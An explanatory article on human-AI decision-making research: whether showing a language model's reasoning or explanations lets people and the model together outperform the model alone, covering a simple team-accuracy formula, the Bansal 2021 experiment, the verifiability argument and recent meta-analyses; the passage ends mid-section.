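# Does showing a language model's reasoning help people and the model do better together than the model alone?

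## What it means for a person and a model to beat the model alone

Language models are programs that answer questions in ordinary text, and many products built on them now show some of the reasoning behind an answer. The reader has to decide what to do with both the answer and the reasoning. Suppose a customer service clerk at a shop asks a model for the last day on which a customer may return a coat. The model answers 26 March, reasoning that the customer ordered on 24 February and the shop allows 30 days. But the shop counts from delivery, which was on 3 March, so the right date is 2 April. A clerk who knows that rule can see the mistake by reading the reasoning, but would have much less to go on with only the date. A clerk who has forgotten the rule may find the reasoning convincing.

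Over a few hundred such requests, the shop could count how often the clerk enters the right date and how often the model's own date is right. The second figure is the model-alone score. If it is higher than the first, the shop's records would be more accurate using the model's dates without the clerk's review.

### What the person sees

Recent models generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that in the trace the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. *Reasoning models*, the corresponding page from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts the trace's length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) per response.

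Most users never see the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newer models leave out even that unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers developers an optional summary. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Too Much?* that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down, which users may not open. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open-weight model to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it.

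There is also the after-the-fact explanation, a justification that a model writes once it has settled on an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, keep these displays apart, and the distinction matters to someone hunting for a mistake. A full trace may contain the wrong turning itself, buried among abandoned attempts. A summary is readable, but whoever or whatever shortened it may have cut the faulty step. An after-the-fact explanation starts from the answer and usually argues for it, so for a wrong answer the reader gets a case for the wrong answer. (A designer can ask for arguments on both sides instead.)

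None of these texts has to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that even raw traces need not reflect the underlying computation. This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a model, but probably a smaller one for the clerk, who needs to know whether the date is right. A line that counts from the wrong day is useful to the clerk even if it played no part in producing the date.

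### Synergy and augmentation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, uses two standards for judging how well a person and an AI do together. Human-AI synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Other researchers call this complementarity. Human augmentation means only that the two together do better than the person alone.

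The word "augmentation" has more than one meaning. As Vaccaro and colleagues define it, a team that achieves synergy also achieves augmentation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "human augmentation" when the team beats the person and "AI augmentation" when the team beats the AI, so "augmentation" alone could mean either. It is clearer to keep the word for cases where the team does better than the unaided person but no better than the model. There is augmentation without synergy, for example, if the clerk alone gets 55% of dates right, the model alone 80% and the clerk with the model 75%.

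Whether 75% is a good result depends on if the shop could do without the clerk. Vaccaro and colleagues say augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In those cases a person has to sign off on the decision, and it is better for that person to be right 75% of the time than 55%. Where nothing prevents full automation, the team should be compared with the model alone, which does better at 80%.

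### Beating the model and beating the answer alone

Whether showing a model's reasoning helps a person and the model beat the model alone depends on two comparisons. The first compares the model alone with a team in which the person sees the model's reasoning. The second compares that team with one in which the person sees only the model's answer, which experimenters call the answer-only condition. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning, because the two teams are otherwise the same.

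The answers can come apart. Suppose the model alone gets 80% of items right. The invented scores below show a case for each combination.

| | Reasoning team beats the answer-only team | Reasoning team does not beat the answer-only team |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning team beats the model (80%)** | Answer only 76%, with reasoning 84% | Answer only 85%, with reasoning 84% |
| **Reasoning team does not beat the model (80%)** | Answer only 70%, with reasoning 77% | Answer only 78%, with reasoning 74% |

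In the lower left cell, people who read the reasoning score seven points higher than people who do not, but the model alone scores higher still. A designer who compared only the two groups of people would call the display a success and miss that the model does better without them. In the upper right cell, the team comfortably beats the model, but the reasoning does not explain the gain, because people who saw only the answer did at least as well. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of earlier work on AI explanations, lists studies in which explanations improved the team's performance but did not raise it above the AI's, and others in which the team outperformed the AI with or without explanations.

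To settle the question, an experiment needs the score of the model working alone and the score of a group that sees the model's answers without its reasoning, on the same items. It also needs the score of people working unaided to establish synergy in the full sense.

### The arithmetic of a joint score

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines two rates that are enough to work out how a person and model together will compare with the model alone. The agreement rate, *a*, is the share of the model's right answers that the person keeps. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. If a clerk rejects the model's wrong date of 26 March but enters 30 March, which is also wrong, that does not count as recovery.

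Let *p* be the model's accuracy on its own. The team can end up right in two ways. The model is right and the person keeps the answer, which happens in a share *ap* of all cases, or the model is wrong and the person puts it right, which happens in a share *r*(1 − *p*). The team's accuracy *T* is the sum:

*T* = *ap* + *r*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the model's own accuracy shows what the person has added:

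*T* − *p* = *r*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *a*)*p*

The first term on the right counts the wrong answers that the person rescues, and the second counts the right answers that the person spoils. The team beats the model when the rescues outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when *r*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*)*p*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* < *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

and the right-hand side is the break-even point. A person with given rates improves on any model less accurate than this and drags down any model more accurate.

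An invented example shows how much the model's accuracy matters. Suppose the clerk keeps 90% of the model's right answers (*a* = 0.9) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.4). The break-even point is a model accuracy of 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, the clerk makes 60 of those wrong and corrects 160 of the other 400. The team finishes with 700 right, ten percentage points above the model. If the model gets 950 right and the clerk's rates stay the same, the clerk makes 95 of those wrong and corrects 20 of the other 50. The team finishes with 875 right, 7.5 percentage points below the model.

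The clerk's skill hasn't changed, but there are now more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. A clerk who corrected every error but spoiled one right answer in ten would bring the team's score to 90.5%, below the model's 95% alone. A clerk who corrected 40% of the errors would have to keep about 98% of the model's right answers to beat it. The most a person can add also falls, from 40 points with a model at 60% to five points with a model at 95%.

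The formula takes *a* and *r* as given and doesn't predict how they will change. They are unlikely to stay the same when the model improves. People may accept more of a better model's answers, which raises *a*, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which lowers *r*. Campagner and colleagues call a version of this the "dominance trap", in which a person gradually loses the habit of correcting a model because it performs much better than they do.

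For synergy, *T* must exceed both the model's score and what the person would have scored unaided. In the earlier example, the model scored 60% and the team scored 70%. If the clerk alone would have scored 75%, the team has beaten the model, but the clerk would have done better without it. This can easily happen. For example, the clerk alone might get 51 of the 60 items that the model gets right and 24 of the 40 that it gets wrong. After seeing the model's answers, the clerk might get 54 of the 60 but only 16 of the 40, gaining three items from the model's right answers and losing eight to its wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, synergy occurs exactly when the person corrects the model's wrong answers more often than they spoil its right ones, and the final decision corrects the person's first judgment more often than it abandons a right one.

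### Relying on the model, and telling right from wrong

People can lose points through overreliance, which is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, defines both this way. In the formula, underreliance is 1 − *a*. Overreliance is 1 − *r* on yes-or-no questions, but when there are more possible answers, 1 − *r* also covers people who rejected a wrong answer and then chose another wrong one.

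How often people follow a model is a poor guide to how well they do. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. On nine yes-or-no questions, the AI would be right on six. A person who follows it on those six and overrules it on the other three scores nine out of nine. A person who also follows it six times, but on all three wrong answers and only three of the right ones, scores three.

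These two people differ in discrimination, which is how well they tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, apart from any general readiness to say yes. Suppose that showing the reasoning raises the share of right answers that people accept from 70% to 85%, and the share of wrong answers that they accept from 50% to 65%. They accept more answers of both kinds but are no better at telling them apart. If the model is right 80% of the time, the team's score on yes-or-no questions still rises from 66% to 75%, because most of the additional answers they accept are right. If the model is right half the time, the score stays at 60%. A rise in joint accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have learned anything from the reasoning, particularly when the model is usually right.

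Even when people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, it can be hard to tell why. Raees and Papangelis explain that a person who agrees with a right answer may have recognised it as right or may already have had the same answer in mind. Many experimenters therefore record the person's own answer before revealing the model's, although few people follow this procedure at work.

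Fernandes and colleagues measure calibration as the gap between people's average confidence and how often they are right, so someone who is 90% sure and 70% correct is overconfident by 20 points. A person can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. For example, a clerk who feels 70% sure of every date and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which dates to check again. Calibration is not in the formula for *T*, but it affects what people do next, since someone who feels sure has little reason to keep looking.

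### Why the reasoning might help, and why it might hurt

Reasoning can expose a mistake that the answer hides. A clerk may see nothing wrong with "26 March", but if the reasoning includes "30 days from the order", the clerk can compare that with the shop's rules. Anthropic's documentation has a good example of reasoning that can be checked. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the largest number that divides both), the model answers 21, and the summary of its reasoning is three lines of division with remainders, starting with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. Anyone who can multiply can check each line, even if they could not have found the method themselves. Reasoning like this raises *r* in the formula, and it may also raise *a* by reassuring a doubtful reader who has checked a right answer.

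Some displayed text gives the reader nothing to check. In OpenAI's sample of a reasoning summary, the question is the capital of France, and the summary calls this a well-known fact and then discusses how brief the reply should be. A reader who didn't know the capital would learn nothing that helped them check the answer. Finding a flaw also doesn't always reveal the right answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI claims that a maze has a way through and highlights a path. The reader can trace the path quickly, but if it runs into a wall, they learn only that this path fails. To find out whether another path works, they would have to solve the maze. A display can therefore make people much better at catching errors while changing *r* less.

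The opposing worry is that reasoning persuades people who haven't checked it, because a fluent, orderly argument feels like evidence. Fernandes and colleagues draw on earlier psychological work in which fluent explanations made people feel that they understood more without improving their comprehension. The same happens to the clerk who has forgotten the delivery rule. The line about the order date gives a reason and the addition is correct, so the clerk loses the small doubt that might have prompted a look at the rulebook. A long trace could also have the opposite effect, if its false starts and second thoughts make a reader doubt a correct answer.

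Persuasion raises *a* and lowers *r*. With an accurate model this can look like a success, because a team that used to reject too many right answers now rejects fewer and its score goes up. But the gain is limited, because once people accept every answer, *a* is 1, *r* is 0 and *T* equals *p*, the model's score on its own.

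## The 2021 experiment on explanations, and the argument that they must make checking easier

In early experiments on AI explanations, people who saw an explanation often did better than people working alone, and the researchers credited the explanation, but the AI alone would have done better still. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) criticized eight earlier results on these grounds. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In another, people guessing house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, while the AI alone was off by $200,000.

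When the AI is that far ahead, a higher team score may only mean that people deferred to it more often. People also have little to contribute, since they may make all the AI's mistakes and others of their own. Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which explanations had a fair chance of producing synergy.

### An AI about as good as the participants

They used three sets of questions. Two sets had 50 questions each on whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. The third had 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further to choose among fixed answers. It could not write out its reasoning.

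The researchers picked reviews so that the AI got 84% right, close to the 87% (beer) and 85% (books) that unaided people had managed in pilot tests. On the LSAT questions the AI got 65% and pilot participants 67%. (Current models can get every question on an LSAT right, so an even match would now need harder questions.)

The participants were 1,626 online workers. Of these, 566 worked on beer reviews, 552 on book reviews and 508 on LSAT questions, with about 100 in each condition. They learned after every question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

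One group worked unaided. A second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, which is a little more than a bare answer-only condition. The remaining groups saw all of that plus an explanation, in one of three forms:

- a case for the AI's answer only
- a case for each of its two likeliest answers
- an "adaptive" display, which gave the second case only when the AI's confidence was low

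For the reviews, a case consisted of highlighted words that had most influenced the AI. One extra group saw the adaptive display with phrases that a researcher had chosen by hand. For the LSAT, the researchers found no program that could write a sensible explanation, so they wrote the arguments themselves, in two sentences at most, for wrong answers as well as right ones. (Other researchers reused these arguments in 2026.)

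### Synergy, but not from the explanations

On the beer reviews, unaided people got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Every team on every set of questions showed this synergy, scoring higher than both unaided people and the AI alone. Without explanations, the AI's help raised people's scores by 2.2% of the unaided score on the book reviews and by 20.1% on the LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues attributed the small gain on books to overlapping mistakes, since the AI correctly judged few of the reviews that people found hard.

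Explanations did not add to the gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the review data and estimated how much each display changed accuracy compared with showing people only the answer and confidence.

| Added to the AI's answer and confidence | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Case for the AI's answer | −1 point | +1 point |
| Case for each side | −2 points | 0 |
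| Adaptive, AI's highlights | −1 point | +1 point |
| Adaptive, researcher's highlights | 0 | 0 |

These figures are uncertain by only about a point either way, so the experiment would probably have detected even a modest benefit. On the LSAT, too, none of the explanations did significantly better than showing just the AI's answer and confidence. Participants liked the hand-picked highlights more (53% of the beer group called them useful, against 38% for the AI's own) but were no more accurate with them.

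The totals stayed flat because two changes roughly cancelled. People who saw a case for the AI's answer did better when the answer was right, but worse on the beer and LSAT tasks when it was wrong. In the formula, *a* went up and *r* went down. When the AI is right 84% of the time, one extra point of *a* adds 0.84 points to the team's score and one lost point of *r* removes 0.16, so *r* has to fall about five times as far as *a* rises before the two cancel. A team's score can therefore stay the same while people get much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

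The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the feedback to trust the AI less. One participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. So explanations don't always persuade people, at least when the mistakes are obvious and people are told about them immediately.

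The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI. In the replies they sorted by theme, 138 people mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI.

### The argument from verifiability

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld both worked on that experiment, and their later review sets out a theory of why explanations so often fail. As Fok and Weld see it, what matters is whether an explanation lets a person verify the answer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

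1. To beat the AI, a person has to keep its right answers and replace its wrong ones, which means telling them apart case by case.
2. Someone who sees only an answer can't verify it without solving the task, and then the AI has saved them no work. Otherwise they can only trust it or ignore it.
3. An explanation improves on this only if checking the answer with its help takes less effort than solving the task.
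4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't show that the answer is right. For many tasks, no explanation could show that.

It follows that explanations will rarely produce synergy.

The second premise doesn't hold for every task. The people who scored 89% on the beer reviews saw no explanation, but they still did better than if they had always trusted the AI or always ignored it. They could read a review in seconds, form their own view and weigh it against the AI's confidence. The premise fits tasks that are slow to solve, where people have no view of their own to weigh.

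Fok and Weld's maze is such a task, since a person can trace a drawn path far faster than they could have found it. Deciding whether 8,051 is a prime number is another. A person working alone might try one divisor after another, but if an AI answers "no, it is 83 × 97", they only have to check one multiplication. Fok and Weld compare these tasks to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find and quick to check.

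Small changes to the task can remove the advantage. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't help much, because the person still has to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would restore synergy.

Some judgments have no steps to check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An AI might explain its prediction by citing the person's age and past arrests. The judge can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is right, since two people with identical records may behave differently. Judging whether a review is positive falls in between. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are real evidence, and only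 someone who reads the rest will see that the answer is wrong. Highlighting works well for a question about where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer.

A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. Someone who rejects an answer because its explanation is faulty may be rejecting a correct one, and someone who suspends judgment still has to solve the task from scratch.

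Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In 24 of them it did not. The teams showed no synergy in 21 of those, and in the other three they achieved synergy with or without explanations. In the remaining five results, which include mazes and trivia questions, the explanation allowed checking and the teams achieved synergy. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Bansal and colleagues also list one of the five, an experiment with a quiz game, among the studies without synergy. The tally therefore illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

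### Checking has to be worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test the idea more directly. In their first experiment, 340 people had to pick the correct exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

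The drawn path did not reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, and people's accuracy rose there too. People could check the path at every size, but it saved them a lot of work only on the largest mazes. Further experiments fit the same account. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow (a drawn path rather than a list of directions such as "left, up, right"), and it fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

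This refines Fok and Weld's third premise, because people seem to check the model's answer when an explanation saves them enough effort. It may also explain the 2021 results. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading a written explanation of a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

An easy-to-read explanation can also take the place of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on hospital shifts. With an explanation on the screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They did not accept significantly more advice, so the study did not demonstrate harm, though harm remains possible.

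### The objection that explanations can help in other ways

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must allow checking. Their argument starts from an ideal reasoner who draws every correct inference from the available information. Write *R*(*V*) for the best average score that this reasoner could get from information *V*, and let *X* be the facts of the case, *Ŷ* the AI's answer and *Z* the explanation. Since the AI's explanation is computed from the facts and the answer, it tells the ideal reasoner nothing new:

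*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people, who miss things. Guo and colleagues divide the possible benefit in two, writing *R*(∅) for the score of a reasoner who knows only how common each outcome is:

*R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) = [*R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅)] + [*R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*)]

The first bracket is what the explanation itself reveals about the right answer, which is what checking relies on. The second is what the facts of the case can add to that, and an explanation can help people use those facts better. For example, a note that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't verify any single answer, but it may prompt a doctor to rely on what they can see in the patient.

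Their reanalysis of the fake hotel reviews seems to support this. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words, which can't help anyone check an answer, raised it by 7. But the AI was far better than people at this task, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would also have raised their scores, and the teams still scored well below the AI. The objection shows that explanations can improve people's decisions without allowing checks, but not that they can make a team more accurate than the AI that way, which is what Fok and Weld doubt.

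The analysis is more useful for choosing which explanations to try. For the beer and book reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected, so a designer could have predicted the disappointing result. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) describes a related method that highlights the information a person is likely to lack.

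### What is different about a reasoning trace

The explanations in these experiments were highlighted words, drawn paths or a couple of sentences of argument. A reasoning trace is much longer, so checking it can take more time than solving the problem. Bansal's participants needed about a minute for an LSAT question, whereas a trace of 3,000 words takes over ten minutes to read. Reading for ten minutes is still worthwhile when the problem would take the reader hours, or when they could not solve it at all, provided they can follow the steps.

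A trace is also in ordinary language, so unlike highlighted words, it can include the rule it applies and the facts it assumes. The reader can look these up, as the shop clerk can look up when the 30 days begin. But fluent writing can also make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

Finally, the model produces the trace on the way to its answer, so the trace may contain the mistake that caused a wrong answer. The LSAT arguments were after-the-fact explanations. In the maze experiments, the researchers made sure that every wrong path went through a wall. Nothing guarantees that a wrong trace will contain such a checkable mistake, so a reader who finds no mistake can't be sure that the answer is right.

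## What pooled experiments show about human-AI teams

Bansal and colleagues found synergy on all three of their tasks, but they had matched the AI to their participants. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it gives a better idea of whether such a result is typical.

The experiments measure performance in different ways, from the percentage of right answers to ratings of a piece of writing, so meta-analysts convert each result to a common scale, such as Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. A pooled *g* averages these values across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a team with a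 *g* of −0.2 would score two percentage points below its comparison group.

### Teams usually beat the person but not the better of the two

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only experiments that reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. (An effect size is a single comparison, so an experiment that tries several displays can supply several.)

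On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (pooled *g* = 0.64), a result called augmentation. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve synergy.

Individual results varied widely around this average. In most of the experiments, people chose among set options or estimated a number. Where researchers scored such tasks by accuracy, the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%), and better than the AI alone in 165 (52%). Some of these gains were probably due to chance. Still, teams beat the AI in only about half of the comparisons, so a single result, whether or not the team won, is weak evidence about human-AI teams in general.

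### Who was better to begin with

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results.

| Type of experiment | Effect sizes | *g* against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating | 34 | +0.19 |
| With an explanation from the AI | 142 | −0.25 |
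| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 |

The largest gap is between teams in which the AI was better at the task than the person and teams in which the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs got 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone (synergy). Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from how often people kept its right answers and replaced its wrong ones (*a* and *r* in the earlier formula). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

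They also compared the teams with the AI alone, regardless of whether the person or the AI was stronger. The pooled *g* was +0.30, with an interval that just includes zero, but this figure averages two opposite situations. When people were better than the AI, the teams beat it by a very large margin (*g* = 2.20), as expected, since people would have beaten it without help. When the AI was better, the teams did worse than it did alone (*g* = −0.53). This last figure is probably the better starting point for anyone considering adding a human reviewer to a model that already outperforms the reviewer.

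Results also differed by type of task, with a loss on decisions and a gain on creative tasks. The gain was not clearly different from zero, but it was clearly better than the loss. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, gives spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples of decision tasks, and summarizing social media posts and generating images as examples of creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think the results differed because creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, which the AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then chose the final answer. Someone who reads a model's answer and reasoning and decides whether to accept them is in the same position.

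Explanations made no significant difference. This agrees with the 2021 experiment but is weaker evidence, because it compares different experiments. The experiments with explanations may have had harder tasks or less accurate AIs, which could hide a benefit or a harm. Most of the systems were also not generative AI, and few of their explanations could have resembled a reasoning trace. Vaccaro and colleagues still concluded that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into choosing the right tasks and dividing the work.

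### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. The new set of studies hardly overlaps with the old one. As of 26 October 2026, it had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In these studies, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

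The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes. In 2024 the researchers excluded experiments that didn't report how the AI scored alone, but this time they included them. Only 54 of the 451 experiments on people working with generative AI reported that score, so the rest can't show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

The change from −0.23 to −0.35 should not be read as a decline, because the two intervals overlap and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results. There is no sign of improvement either. In the 2024 data, the pooled result rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which the researchers cautiously called possible progress. The results for generative AI give no reason to think that the rise continued.

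AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, in these steps:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. A search agent looked up every paper that cited an accepted paper, and every paper that an accepted paper cited. Newly accepted papers became starting points for the next round, which brought the total to 15,495 records.
3. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.
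4. A reviewing agent looked for the full text of each of these, read it and kept 420.
5. An extracting agent copied out the average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants, along with features such as the type of task.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT models. To check them, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 redo a random sample of 30 papers at each of the last three steps. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions, where the disagreements were borderline cases, and with 83% of the full-text decisions, where the disagreements were papers it could not open. At the third step, it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. That is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained an error, a random sample of 30 would still include none of those papers about 4% of the time, and two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked 30 papers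 per step themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

The update's one new result on explanations is that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such difference for synergy. This pattern would be expected if explanations mainly persuade people to accept answers from an AI that is better than they are, but it would also fit if explanations help people understand the problem. The researchers warn that they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They report no separate results for reasoning traces. Chatbots also tend to give some reasons even when an experimenter doesn't ask for them, so the experiments with and without explanations are probably not cleanly separated.

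The feature associated with more synergy was a division of labour, in which people and the AI handled different parts of the task (*p* = 0.031). The 2024 data showed a trend in the same direction, but from only four effect sizes. In one of those earlier experiments, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. This arrangement was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.

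Results from health care are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies. In that analysis, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

### When people find out whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) challenge this pessimism most directly. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, they reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. Participants usually had very little. In a typical study, they came for one session, answered about 30 questions without practice and never found out which of their answers were right.

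Feedback after each case might help people learn to spot the model's mistakes. Suppose the shop clerk handles 30 returns with the model's help, and the model gets the date wrong whenever its reasoning counts from the day of the order. Without feedback, the clerk has no way to discover this. If someone reveals the right date after each case, the clerk may notice the pattern by the tenth return and start looking for that line in the reasoning. The clerk can then use the reasoning to tell when the model is wrong, even without knowing the rule at the start.

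Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for studies with and without such feedback.

| Type of study | Effect sizes | *g* against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

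Among studies with explanations, feedback was associated with a *g* 0.60 higher, and Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% chance that the true difference is above zero. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

The evidence for this is thin. All 98 effect sizes with feedback come from ten studies, and the 24 with both feedback and explanations come from only four. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is again between different experiments. Berger and colleagues added each feature from the 2024 meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the result never changed, but four studies can differ from the rest in many ways at once. There is also some doubt about how the effect sizes were sorted,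 because Berger and colleagues count 172 with explanations, while the original table has 142.

One of the four studies is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which every participant got feedback and explanations did not increase synergy. The people and the AI were evenly matched, which also favoured synergy, with or without feedback.

Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that recorded each answer in order. Over time, people came to follow a better-performing AI more closely if they had useful signals to learn from. This learning by itself can only bring them up to the AI's score.

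The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also weakened the claim in their title, where they called human learning "crucial" for synergy in the December 2025 version and "understudied but promising" in the revised one. The case for such experiments is strong, since Lai and colleagues, in an earlier survey, found feedback in only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decisions.

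It is also unknown whether the result carries over to language models. Stefan Herzog, one of the study's leaders, says in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot could make it easier to provide personalized feedback and explanations. But he says people still need another way to find out what is correct, because the chatbot may be wrong. For the clerk, that might be a supervisor who checks a sample of the dates, but in many jobs people learn the right answer months later or never.

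### A different measure of synergy

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a result that looks far more favourable. Riedl and Weidmann analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered questions first alone and then while chatting with one of two older language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann estimate a "synergy" of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

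These figures measure the gain over the person alone. Write *H* for the person's unaided accuracy and, as before, *p* for the model's and *T* for the team's. The meta-analyses start from

*T* − max(*H*, *p*)

and divide it by the standard deviation. Riedl and Weidmann's headline figure is

*T* − *H*

after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people. The two differences are equal when the person is at least as accurate as the model. When the model is better, the second is larger by *p* − *H*, the model's lead over the person.

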